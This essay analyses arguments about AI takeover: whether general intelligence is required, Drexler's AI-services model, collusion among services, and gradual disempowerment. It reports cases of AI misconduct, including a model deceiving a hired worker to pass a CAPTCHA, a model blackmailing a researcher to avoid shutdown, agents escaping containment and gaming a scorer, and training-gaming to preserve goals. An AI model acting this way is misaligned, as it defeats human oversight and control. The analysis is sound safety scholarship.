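An AI that had seized a country's factories would have to cope with breakdowns nobody had predicted, while the people who normally fixed them fought against it. Some sceptics think difficulties like these rule out a takeover by any AI without general intelligence. The full argument has four steps:

1. An AI trying to take over would meet unforeseen obstacles and intelligent opponents in many fields.
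2. Only general intelligence could cope with them.
3. AI does not have general intelligence, or the term means nothing when people apply it to machines.
4. So takeover scenarios fail.

The first step is hard to dispute, since defeating an army and running a power grid have little in common. The argument could go wrong at the second or third step, and the writers who come closest to making it disagree about both.

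### Who holds which part

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) comes closest to making the whole argument. It accepts that narrow systems already misbehave, sometimes with dire results, but says the harm stays within particular domains. It says general intelligence would be "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on misalignment. Because general intelligence still seemed remote in July 2025, the article advises policymakers to spend most of their effort on more urgent problems.

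Some people who worry about narrow AI also accept the second step. Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* warns that a model with expertise in a single field could help someone make a bioweapon or carry out large-scale cyberattacks. But it says loss of control does "rely on the existence of AGI". It gives no reason for this, so its agreement adds little to the sceptics' case.

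Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, attacks the concept of general intelligence in a journal paper, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). According to Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI write this paper* (2024), which summarises an earlier version, Mueller finds three connected fallacies in stories of AI catastrophe. The first is that a machine could have a general intelligence like a human's, the second is attributing human-like goals and a wish for self-preservation to machines, and the third concerns how much power superior calculation would bring.

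Narayanan and Kapoor's (2025) case doesn't depend on AI staying weak, although in *AI as Normal Technology* they call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized", which sounds like the third step. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if its capabilities advance rapidly, because many of the limits on its power are external to the technology.

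In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman reject the third step, at least for the sake of argument, by assuming that a single system will one day far outperform all humans in many fields. They call this assumption necessary for loss of control, so they accept something like the second step, but they think humans could keep control even if such a system existed.

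### Whether only general intelligence could cope

The argument for the second step is that nobody can list in advance the skills needed for unforeseen problems. An AI designing a new weapon could not calculate everything beforehand. It would have to run experiments, which take time and might attract attention, and change its plan when they failed. If the authorities then cut off its supplies, it would need a new supplier as well as a new design. Handling such problems requires learning and combining knowledge from different fields, two of the three senses of generality.

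Brookings gives a different reason, that the harm from narrow systems stays within their domains, but some of its own examples cross domains. In one test, researchers told GPT-4 to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out software, by hiring a person to solve it. The model pretended to have poor eyesight so that the worker would help. In another test, an Anthropic model threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it finished its work. Both models used knowledge of people to get around an obstacle to a computer task. If these models count as narrow, then narrow systems can already combine skills in the way that worries people; otherwise, AI already has some of the generality that it lacks according to the third step.

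The size of the harm also depends on what a system controls. A program that could only balance a power grid could still black out a continent. That would not be a takeover, though, and the second step may still be true of everything an AI would have to do afterwards to take over.

**Several specialised systems** might together handle the problems a takeover would involve. One system could assign work to the rest, just as a laboratory manager can direct chemists who are better at chemistry. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 divided up their work in this way, although nobody had designed them to. A sceptic can answer that a team able to handle any problem is itself generally intelligent. That is a reasonable use of the term, but to support the third step, the sceptic would then have to show that the team has serious gaps. Evidence that each model has them wouldn't be enough,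 because the team might not share them.

People can also supply abilities that an AI lacks, knowingly or not. The podcaster Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, points out that if intelligence means being able to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. Stalin controlled a state full of people who designed tanks and ran steelworks, so he didn't have to do either himself. An AI that gained control of an institution could use its members' range of skills in the same way. But Stalin had a party, a police force and a recognised office, and he could judge the people around him. An AI would need some way of getting the same obedience, and its helpers would probably stop cooperating once they understood what they were helping with.

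Speed and numbers can sometimes substitute for flexibility too. Bacteria become resistant to new antibiotics without understanding any of them, because there are so many bacteria that a few are likely to have a useful mutation. Similarly, a million copies of a hacking program could try a million different attacks, and only one would have to work. This is effective when a failed attempt does little to hurt the chances of later ones. It would be much less useful in a war, where a failed attack shows the enemy what to expect and may destroy the equipment needed for the next one.

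These replies show that no single AI would need every ability, but they don't show that a collection of rigid specialists could take over. If a plan failed, something in the collection, or somebody helping it, would have to notice and think of another.

### Whether an AI must excel at everything at once

Another objection is that it seems unlikely that any AI would have all the skills a takeover might require. These might include strategic planning, hacking, persuasion and engineering, all at a very high level, and no human is among the best in the world at all four.

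Suppose that by some date an AI has a 50 per cent chance of being good enough at each of the four. If the chances are independent, the probability that it is good enough at all of them is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625, or about 6 per cent

If the four abilities always arrive together, the probability is 50 per cent, and adding a fifth requirement would not change it. If the abilities are independent, a fifth would halve the probability to about 3 per cent. The probability therefore depends more on how closely the abilities are linked than on how many there are.

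The table also includes two intermediate cases, which assume that uncertainty about each ability follows a bell curve centred on the level required. The last column shows what happens if people or another AI can make up for any one missing ability.

| How the abilities are linked | All four needed | Any three are enough |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 6 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 20 per cent | 40 per cent |
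| Correlation of 0.8 | 31 per cent | 44 per cent |
| Always arrive together | 50 per cent | 50 per cent |

Outside help makes the biggest difference when the abilities are independent, as the objection assumes. In that case, supplying one missing ability makes success five times as likely.

AI abilities do seem to be linked. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed the scores of dozens of language models on standard benchmarks. A single underlying factor accounted for about 80 per cent of the variation, so a model that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. Humans specialise partly because each person has only one lifetime to practise, whereas one training run can cover law, programming and chemistry, and developers can copy the trained model as often as they like.

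This finding doesn't show that AI belongs in the bottom row of the table. Much of the correlation arises because the comparison includes both small, weak models and large, strong ones. It is weaker evidence about whether the best model is equally good at everything, and Transformer describes progress so far as jagged, with models superhuman in some areas and well behind people in others. The benchmarks also test little that resembles leading a long campaign or repairing a turbine. Even if two abilities improve together, one may reach a dangerous level years before the other, because that level may be much higher for the second.

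Specialised systems may also stay ahead of general ones. For example, a language model that plays passable chess still loses to a dedicated chess program. This is a good reason to doubt that any single AI will be the best at everything. It is less reassuring about takeover, because AIs with different specialities could work together.

*AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey of sceptical arguments, describes an older form of the conjunction objection. On this view, a long series of "ifs" must all come true for AI to become an existential risk, and a failure at any point would prevent the catastrophe. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer that AI is already harmful and that the right machine in the wrong hands would be a disaster. That may be so, but it changes the subject from takeover to misuse, and a sceptic who thinks takeover is a long chain of unlikely events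 could accept it.

Sceptics have a stronger argument about how capable an AI would need to be. Its chance of taking over depends on how its abilities compare with those of everyone trying to stop it, who will also have AI. If the same advance makes both attackers and defenders better at hacking, the attackers may be no closer to winning. If the abilities needed for takeover are highly correlated, one system is more likely to have them all, but that is no reason to expect it to be far ahead of its rivals.

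### Why superior intelligence might not win a long contest

Barak and Edelman base their case on this comparison with rivals. They distinguish AI with short-term goals, such as designing a bridge or writing software, from AI with long-term goals, such as maximising a company's value over ten years. People can judge a bridge design before it is built, but they can't confidently judge a ten-year strategy until they have tried it. They argue that in a struggle for control, a long-term AI would face humans aided by short-term AI. It would therefore have to be much better than humans with that help, not just better than unaided humans.

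Barak and Edelman doubt that AI would have much advantage over humans in long-term planning, because processing more information helps less as plans get longer. A powerful computer greatly improves a weather forecast for the next few days, but for a date far enough ahead, even the best forecast is little better than the seasonal average, which a simple method can provide. Companies and countries are also hard to predict because they involve so many people reacting to one another. Barak and Edelman imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They expect AI to help greatly with engineering but to have little or no advantage as chief executive.

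Barak and Edelman cite test scores that Swedish men received when they entered the army. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees about 0.85, and mayors about 0.6, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. They argue that if fast, accurate reasoning were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the very top of the range.

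The Swedish figures are weak evidence about AI. They show who becomes a leader, which may depend on family, charm or ambition, not whether cleverer leaders do better. They also cover only the human range. The forecasting argument is stronger, but it applies to both sides. If nobody can see five years ahead, humans can't reliably tell which small concession to an AI will matter by then. The contest would then depend more on resources, speed and the ability to react. Humans have most of the resources today, but an AI running in many copies might react faster.

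Barak and Edelman also think long-term planning is hard to train. If every step carries a 5 per cent risk of a dead end, a system has about a 60 per cent chance of reaching a reward 10 steps away, but only a 0.6 per cent chance of reaching one 100 steps away. It would hardly ever succeed at the longer task, so it would have little to learn from. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding progress along the way if they can tell what counts as progress, which is easier in programming than in politics.

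*AI will change the world but won’t take it over* adds that systems trained on short tasks have no reason to develop long-term goals unless such goals help with those tasks. For example, GPT-3 learned to predict the next word. If it had aimed to maximize its total score over a long passage, it could have written "blah" repeatedly, because the next word is easy to predict after ten repetitions, but it didn't. A commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy describes another way such goals could persist. A system that had somehow acquired a long-term goal would have a reason to perform well in training, so that training wouldn't change the goal. Almost any long-term goal would provide this reason, so good performance on short tasks can't rule one out.

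Barak and Edelman's argument doesn't depend on whether AI is general. If it counts against a brilliant generalist, it also counts against a specialist in strategy. It directly concerns the success premise, and it depends on whether the AI assistants on the human side are nearly as strong as the AI they oppose and whether people can trust them.

### Limits outside the machine

Narayanan and Kapoor reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Wladawsky-Berger quotes their proposal to split intelligence into two concepts, capability and power. A very capable system might have no bank account, legal authority or equipment. They doubt that an AI could become superintelligent by improving its own design, because this would not remove external obstacles. They also think people can control AI without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

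Recent experience gives some reason to doubt that last claim. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and it failed despite being a leading company with a strong interest in containing them. Control may still be possible, since better precautions might have prevented the attack.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at two tasks that bear on takeover: forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think few real tasks are like chess, where human limitations let a computer win easily. But in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI increased donations to charity by about three times as much as professional fundraisers did. Giving money away is at least slightly against one's financial interest, so this counts against the prediction about persuasion.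 However, the sums were a few pence, and persuading a general to surrender an army would be a very different task.

### Whether AI still lacks generality

Much of the evidence for the third step is out of date. Brookings relied partly on a survey of 475 AI researchers published in March 2025, in which 76 per cent thought scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce general intelligence. It listed weaknesses in long-term planning, continual learning, memory and dealing with the physical world. It also found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research at the level of an ordinary human technician. Just over a year later, agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did all the engineering for two research projects, although reviewers rejected the resulting papers.

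Some people think AI already has general intelligence. A commentary in *Nature* argues that large language models are AGI because they show enough breadth and depth in many fields, judged by the standard people apply to other humans, which doesn't require perfection. Salvaggio (2026) discusses the commentary in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*. He is sceptical, and thinks the claim works only "if we squint".

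The two sides may mean different things by "general intelligence". If it means breadth, the third step is now hard to defend, since one language model can discuss medicine, write software and translate poetry. If it means the ability to learn, the evidence is mixed, since a language model with fixed internal settings can pick up a new task from examples but doesn't permanently change as a result. The third step is most plausible if general intelligence means combining skills as a takeover would require, because no public test has shown an AI using skills from many fields together in a long plan against determined opponents.

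### If the concept is empty

Mueller's version avoids these disputes by denying that the idea of a generally intelligent machine makes sense. But if "general intelligence" means nothing when applied to machines, then the sceptical argument's second step, that only a generally intelligent machine could take over, is also meaningless. A sceptic can argue either that takeover requires general intelligence and AI lacks it, or that the concept is confused, but not both in the same argument.

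The charge that general intelligence is an empty concept also doesn't apply to arguments that don't use it. The claim that an AI can find software flaws faster than people repair them, plan several months ahead and persuade employees to help has a clear meaning, though it may be false. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply similarly to a sceptic who regards intelligence as a messy collection of rules of thumb, each suited to a particular task. They say that even if this is right, a machine that had mastered all our rules of thumb would still be dangerous.

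Mueller's other two points do not depend on the concept of general intelligence. Mueller is right that we should not assume a machine wants to survive because people do. This counts against careless versions of the motive premise, but it does not apply to the planner in the earlier calculation, which sought a resource only because it helped with a task. Mueller is also right to question how much power calculation alone can bring, and no definition of intelligence can settle that question.

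### What remains of the sceptics' case

The claim that takeover is impossible without general intelligence is too strong. To support it, the second step would have to rule out every combination of specialised systems, human helpers and sheer numbers, and nobody has done that. There is much better support for the weaker claim that an AI system, or a group of them, would probably fail to keep control of humanity if it could not learn from setbacks and combine skills from different fields. Anyone who predicts a takeover by limited AI has to explain where those abilities would come from.

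This weaker claim is no reason to ignore AI until it becomes general. A company could supply the missing flexibility by connecting several limited systems, without improving any of them. An AI could also misjudge its chances and attempt a takeover. Even if the sceptics were right that the attempt would fail, it could kill ten million people before anyone stopped it.

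## Risk from many AI services without a general agent

Drexler expects AI to become generally capable through the connection of limited systems. In his 2019 model, comprehensive AI services (CAIS), machines could eventually do any intellectual task far better than people, without anyone needing to build a general agent. If he is right, takeover by such an agent becomes less likely, but other dangers remain, including several that he lists.

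### How services add up to general capability

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. For example, a self-driving car gives its passenger a ride, and inside the car one program gives another a description of the road. Some systems act for no client, and he thinks it makes more sense to describe those by their goals.

His argument for general capability assumes, as many of his opponents do, that advances in AI will let people gradually automate every human task. AI development consists of such tasks, so people will automate it too, and making new services will itself become a service.

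Suppose a fish market wants a program that grades fish from photographs, and none exists. One AI system asks the staff what they mean by a good fish. Others propose designs, collect photographs, train a grader and compare its grades with the staff's. The market receives a program that grades fish and can't build anything. The next day, a shipping firm asks the same group of systems for something else.

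None of these systems could grade fish beforehand, but together they could supply a program that did. Drexler counts this open-ended capacity as general intelligence, and equates "comprehensive" in CAIS with "general" in AGI. The collection as a whole has the breadth, the development process does the learning, and the systems combine their abilities by passing work to one another.

He also argues that customers would have little reason to want anything else. A fish grader that could redesign itself would be no better at grading fish and much harder to test.

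### Broad knowledge in a bounded task

The translation program described earlier had wide knowledge but no long-range goal. Drexler also uses translation to show that developers can bound a task without defining it formally. A translation system takes in text and puts out text. Its training data, measure of success and computing budget limit the task, so developers don't have to define translation or list everything the system must not do.

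He cites a Google system that learned to translate in both directions between 12 pairs of languages. It represented sentences with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language. The system had apparently learned something about meaning, but it still only translated. He warns, however, that similar understanding could create enormous risks in an autonomous company that maximised profit without constraint.

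Translation is an easy case because, unlike engineering design, it doesn't require plans for changing the world. A system that designs spacecraft has to model the physical world, make plans, and talk to people. Bostrom worried that a question-answering machine with these abilities might use its questioners as tools.

Drexler answers by dividing the work. One component discusses with engineers what they want, and another turns their wishes into a technical specification. Software then repeatedly generates, simulates and scores designs, and other systems look for faults before anyone builds the spacecraft. No component has the job of getting it built. Human involvement doesn't hinder the work, because finding out what people want is part of designing something for them.

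The component that talks to people might still manipulate them, depending on how developers score its advice. Suppose a plan would be worth 100 to a client who adopted it. An honest description gives a 40 per cent chance of adoption, and an exaggerated one gives 90 per cent. If developers score the advice by its expected results, the two descriptions earn

0.4 × 100 = 40 and 0.9 × 100 = 90

so training favours exaggeration. Drexler proposes scoring advice by what would happen *if* the client followed it. Both descriptions then earn 100, and exaggeration gains nothing. He admits that competition could undo this, because customers may choose whichever system gives the most appealing advice.

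He relies heavily on training for efficiency to keep services within their tasks, much as designers strip a race car of everything that doesn't make it faster. But some bad behaviour improves the measured result. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were mainly trying to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. If developers trained agents on scores obtained this way, stronger optimisation would encourage the behaviour.

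### Why a system of services need not be one agent

People sometimes assume that a large group of advanced AIs would in effect be a single agent with a single set of goals. This assumption draws partly on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions will act as if it were maximising the expected value of some quantity, called its utility. Drexler points out that an agent can meet these conditions trivially, by doing nothing or by acting only once.

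A group of consistent agents need not be consistent itself. Suppose three services rank three bridge designs:

| Service | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

If they compare the designs by majority vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so no utility function fits those choices. Drexler adds that people can use disagreement among services, for example by having one propose a plan and another criticize it.

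A group of AI services can be dangerous without a shared utility function, just as a parliament with inconsistent preferences can start a war. It matters more whether the services would cooperate against people. Drexler thinks developers can easily prevent such collusion among systems that answer questions by using many systems with different knowledge and roles, giving them no memory of earlier problems, and arranging the work so that any one critic can expose a deceptive answer.

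Adding more critics does little for safety unless the critics differ from one another. Suppose each critic has a 10 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive plan. If the critics are independent, the plan gets past 20 of them about 12 per cent of the time, and past 50 about 0.5 per cent of the time. But if the 50 critics are copies of one model and always reach the same verdict, it gets past all of them 90 per cent of the time.

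The July attack had several features that Drexler lists as favouring collusion. The agents had similar tasks, could read one another's messages and did not need everyone to take part. The attack shows that a large group can collude when its developer fails to keep the members apart. It doesn't refute Drexler's claim, since nobody had arranged those agents as he recommends.

### Which premises the model weakens

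The services model weakens the motive premise because it allows AI to be very capable without having long-range goals. If most advanced AI consists of services that perform bounded tasks, evidence that AI is becoming very capable is not evidence that it will seek power. The model also weakens the success premise, because a dangerous agent would appear in a world that already had very capable AI for security. Carlsmith likewise expects any APS systems to exist alongside many systems that lack planning or strategic awareness, some of which might help people manage the risk.

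The model does not weaken the capability premise, and services could help an agent succeed by supplying abilities it lacks. Carlsmith also notes that a power-seeking system might make better use of automated infrastructure than of infrastructure that relies on people. The services' effect on the success premise therefore depends on who controls them and how well they are protected.

Drexler does not claim that a world of many AI services without a general agent would be safe. Services could help people build dangerous AGI agents, and because so many people want AGI, he thinks someone will probably build it unless others actively prevent it. Services could also help people who intend harm. Some services would disrupt jobs, privacy or military security even if nobody intended harm, and others would harm people while pleasing them, as addictive games do.

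He also worries that services working together could start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He sees no sharp line between agents and other systems. He thinks adaptive agents would be especially hard to deal with if people deliberately built them to pursue open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible.

### Specialists working together or alone

Carlsmith describes how specialised systems could together do a chief executive's long-term planning. One system generates plans, and another predicts how each would affect the company's earnings. A third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the chosen plan into tasks. No component aims to raise the company's earnings, but the whole system plans with that objective and can have strategic awareness.

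The designers built this agent deliberately because they wanted something that planned. Drexler accepts that people could build agents out of services. He would answer that a divided system at least gives people places to inspect the work and to test or replace components. Carlsmith agrees that people could do some of the tasks themselves and so keep a check on the rest. But he expects pressure to remove these people as AI gets faster, because waiting for them would delay the whole system.

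Specialisation could still make a system safer. Carlsmith compares a broadly skilled system with one that is excellent at a certain kind of science but poor at hacking, persuasion and military strategy. The second seems much less dangerous but could be about as useful for curing cancer.

However, people may not always choose the specialized system. The camera in a phone is worse than the best separate camera, but most people would rather carry one device. A single assistant for email, appointments and travel is easier to work with than three separate ones that have to coordinate. A factory with general-purpose robots may not need new ones when its product changes.

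A specialized system can also be dangerous by itself. Carlsmith's examples include a system that is good at breaking into computers and copying itself, one that can design a new biological virus, and one that controls automated weapons. These examples support the possibility of catastrophe more than that of lasting takeover, since a system that released a virus might have no way to rule the survivors.

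### Tools and agents

Developers could avoid dangerous agents by building only "tools", which provide information and leave every action to people. The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would be less intelligent, efficient and valuable than agents that act and learn for themselves.

Carlsmith quotes a passage from Gwern that illustrates the economic part of the argument. A person using a map program really wants to arrive without having to drive, rather than just get directions. A human trader can't use advice to buy a share that will be a good purchase for only a few microseconds. Gwern allows that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow the shift from tools to agents, but thinks the economic pressure toward it will always be there.

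*Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the companion website to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that today's companies are trying to make AI more agentic because users want it and it makes business sense. The site campaigns for a cause, but its account of the commercial incentive is plausible.

An older argument, *Tools want to become agents*, is that an AI tool asked for the best way to reach a goal may recommend that it carry out the plan itself, because it may be the most useful resource the user has. The tool doesn't have to want anything for this to happen. The user can refuse, or ask for plans in which the AI takes no further part, but might then have to accept a worse plan.

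Training methods might also favour agents. Carlsmith credits Richard Ngo with suggesting that developers may find it easiest to train agents with a broad understanding of the world and then adapt them to particular jobs. This would be most attractive for jobs with little training data, because a system that already understood the world would need fewer examples.

Much of this is compatible with Drexler's model, which allows for agents that perform services, such as self-driving cars. He mainly objects to agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals. Carlsmith notes that many of Drexler's arguments about the low value of agents therefore don't apply to the systems Carlsmith worries about, which need neither feature. Even a bounded service, such as running a factory for a year, may last long enough for seeking power to be worthwhile.

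Drexler also thinks economic and military pressure will affect some decisions much more than others. Missile defence and fast share trading leave no time for a person to approve each action. Strategic decisions usually do leave time, and an AI that could make an excellent one could instead suggest several excellent options for a person to choose from. For example, American planners have spent decades on nuclear strategy, even though the strategy allows for an attack at very short notice.

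This is a good reason to doubt that competition will force leaders to hand over every decision, but it is less reassuring if they can't judge the options. A minister who chooses among plans that nobody in the ministry understands still has the authority to decide but may have little control.

### Foundation models

A more recent objection concerns how developers build AI. Drexler thought it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to produce both witty conversation and skilful driving. He expected developers to build broad systems from focused components. Since then, developers have made enormous progress with foundation models, which they train on a wide range of data and then adapt to particular tasks. One language model can translate, write software and answer medical questions.

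Sharing a model can also make automation more sudden. Suppose a company wants to automate 1,000 tasks. It could train a separate system for each task at $20 million each, or $20 billion in all. Or it could spend $5 billion on a foundation model and $1 million adapting it to each task, or $6 billion in all. Spending $5 billion on separate systems would automate 250 tasks. The same amount spent on the foundation model would automate none, but another $1 billion would then automate all 1,000.

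Real models become general gradually, so the change would be less abrupt than this. But dangerous abilities in several fields could still arrive closer together than if each service were trained separately, which would leave people less time to learn from the first. The high initial cost also means that a few companies may supply the models behind most services. Regulators would have fewer developers to watch, but a fault in one model could affect thousands of services.

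Defenders of the services model can reply that it describes how people organise AI work, however the components are built. In 2019, Drexler recommended considering what a service does separately from how developers implement it. A general model can fill a narrow role if developers give it suitable instructions and further training. Developers also have a reason to produce smaller, specialised versions, which cost less to run. General ability can therefore make specialised services easier to provide.

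That reply supports the economic picture better than the safety argument. Drexler expected that an efficient translation system would never be able to plan a vehicle's path, because the extra ability would waste resources. But a language model that works as a translator may also be able to write an attack program. Its instructions limit what it does but don't remove its other abilities, so a user who gets around the instructions can use those abilities. The model can also play the part of an agent with long-term goals if someone asks it to.

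AI agents in 2026 partly fit both the services model and the general-agent model. Anthropic uses a separate monitor to check its internal agents, which resembles the division of labour in the services model.

But the agents themselves are much broader than the specialised components Drexler had in mind, and some work for a long time. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested each had six days to take a project from hypothesis to finished paper. Because developers are giving bounded tasks to general models, safety depends more on how long the tasks last and what the agents can access. It also depends on whether the systems that check the agents differ enough from them to notice what the agents would miss.

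## Gradual loss of control through systems that are each limited

Suppose Drexler is right, and AI develops as a collection of services that never seek power. People could still lose control of their economies, governments and cultures if these stopped depending on people. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call such dangers systemic risks and note that they don't require any single AI system to behave badly.

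### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need human labour and thought to function. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more, although it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

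In the United States, about 60 per cent of national output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of output. Companies produce coffee because people can pay for it, and most people can pay because somebody needs their work. If AI did the work, most income would by default no longer go to workers, and companies would have less reason to make what workers want.

Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gave many of them a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will obey. A government that taxed AI profits and used automated security forces would need its citizens much less. It could also predict and suppress their protests more easily.

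Culture has depended on people because only people could spread ideas. An ideology that ruins the communities that hold it can spread for a time, but it tends to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated ideas, an ideology could keep spreading while it ruined its human followers.

Each loss can speed up the others. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying for more automation. A government could tax those companies and support everyone else, but citizens would then depend on the state for their income, and the state would no longer depend on their taxes.

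People might stay rich and lose only their influence, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people could no longer meet their basic needs, for instance because automated businesses outbid them for land and energy.

### The production web

Christiano described an earlier version of this process in *What failure looks like* (2019). Trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An automated police force that learned to reduce reported crime could do so by suppressing complaints. People would correct such measures for a while, until the system became too complex for them to understand. Investors would still own companies, but their advisers might manipulate them into thinking they were influencing the world.

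Critch's "production web", from *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), follows the process through an imaginary economy:

1. Companies buy software that analyses their finances and staff relations and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do almost all of their work.
2. Companies that keep human managers make deals more slowly and fall behind.
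3. Mostly automated companies in materials, construction, property and utilities trade with one another and with robot manufacturers. Together they can operate without anyone else.
4. They replace their remaining workers, who receive generous retirement packages. Human-run banks are too slow for them, so they switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose track of what they are doing.
5. Goods become very cheap. Courts that judge companies by their benefit to consumers find no harm.
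6. People realise that the companies do not serve their long-term interests, but they now rely on them for basic needs and can't stop them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

Critch then varies the story. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, banks automate to keep up and governments demand detailed reports, but the companies move to countries with looser rules, and stricter countries either relax their rules or fall behind. Every version ends the same way because competition pushes in the same direction whoever takes each step. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't much matter who walks in front. Correcting or closing a single company would therefore not stop the process.

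The story shows how competition could remove people from production, but its last step also depends on some misalignment. One commenter asked where in the story an automated company that served its shareholders would use resources against their interests. Critch's companies are somewhat misaligned, because they learn opaque objectives in training that only loosely match "maximising production". Kulveit and colleagues try to make their case without assuming misalignment. They argue that the economy as a whole could move away from what people want even if every AI system followed its instructions.

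### Collapse through accumulated damage

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh draws a broader distinction in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, typically caused by a single superintelligent system. In an accumulative catastrophe, many AI systems cause smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated videos have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has weakened democracy. A cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust the news cannot agree on a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

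Kasirzadeh describes institutions that break down, whereas Kulveit and colleagues worry about institutions that could run extremely well without serving people. Her scenario therefore needs much less automation, but the permanence of the damage is harder to explain, because past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection explains how a collapse could spread everywhere, but not why the survivors could never rebuild.

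### How much work AI would have to take over

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people in nearly every kind of thinking, which sounds like general intelligence. For the restatement test, we can replace this with "a collection of systems that together do most of the work that institutions depend on". The premise is still supported, because a tax program, an armed drone and a program that writes songs could each make an institution less dependent on people without coordinating with one another.

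The argument thus requires a broad range of capabilities across the economy rather than in any single system. Much of the combining happens through markets, as managers buy different systems and connect them. Learning also matters at this level, because people keep a role if new kinds of work appear faster than developers can automate them. No system needs strategic awareness or a long planning horizon, so the argument does not need the motive premise, but it relies heavily on the correction premise.

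Workers could lose most of their bargaining power while some jobs still need people. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified projection, based on simulations by the economists Korinek and Suh, in which AI takes over a growing share of tasks. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete.

Whether those last jobs would protect everyone depends on who could do them. Suppose an economy with 100 million workers needs people for only 1 per cent of its jobs, or 1 million. If 50 million people could do them, employers would have 50 candidates for each job and could easily replace strikers. If only the 1 million people in the jobs could do them, they could stop the economy by striking. But they might use this power to bargain for themselves and ignore the other 99 million. Governments funded by oil already keep elites and armies loyal by sharing the revenue with them.

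A few essential human roles would therefore stop the process only if the people in them acted in everyone else's interest. An army that had to recruit from the whole population would protect the public better than people with a scarce technical skill would, because its soldiers would have friends and relatives among the people they might have to fire on.

### Whether owners and voters could stay in charge

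If AI systems do what people tell them, shareholders could order their companies to serve human needs, and voters could elect governments that tax the profits. This is a serious objection to any version of the argument for gradual loss of control in which the systems are obedient.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI would work too quickly and on too large a scale for people to supervise it closely. Owners who insisted on close supervision would lose business to those who did not. They also cite an argument by Beren Millidge that wealth is not enough to keep power during rapid growth. English landowners started the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. However, the entrepreneurs were also people, so the example does not show that humans as a whole can lose power to machines.

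*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, argues that countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman have little incentive to look after their citizens because their income comes from oil. It calls on governments to pass the tax before automation weakens their own incentive to do so.

The comparison supports a weaker conclusion. Saudi Arabia spends heavily on its citizens while giving them little political say, which resembles relative disempowerment more than absolute. Norway also earns a great deal from oil, but it was a democracy before the oil was found and has remained one. Established institutions may therefore survive a large income that does not come from citizens. But Norway still needs its people's work and taxes, so its experience doesn't show whether democracy would survive if the state needed neither.

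### Whether past automation is a good guide

Societies have automated much work before, and people usually ended up better off. Kulveit and colleagues respond that earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving, washing clothes or arithmetic, and left people to do more complex ones. A person using a calculator still has to know which sum to do, but AI can increasingly decide which sum is needed and then do it.

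This reply depends on the claim about coverage. If AI remained poor at repairs, childcare or any other large field, displaced workers could move into it, and employers and governments would still need them. If developers could automate each new job within a year, people would hardly have time to train for it. Past automation is reassuring about the first case but is weak evidence about the second.

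### Whether people could reverse the process

Without a hostile AI, people might notice the problem and correct it. Christiano said in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that he thinks this eventually becomes impossible. Once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI workers, they have no other way of getting it done, and the AI workers could stop them from taking it back. Only the second reason assumes that the AI would resist. A country that relies on obedient machines to grow all its food may still be unable to switch them off.

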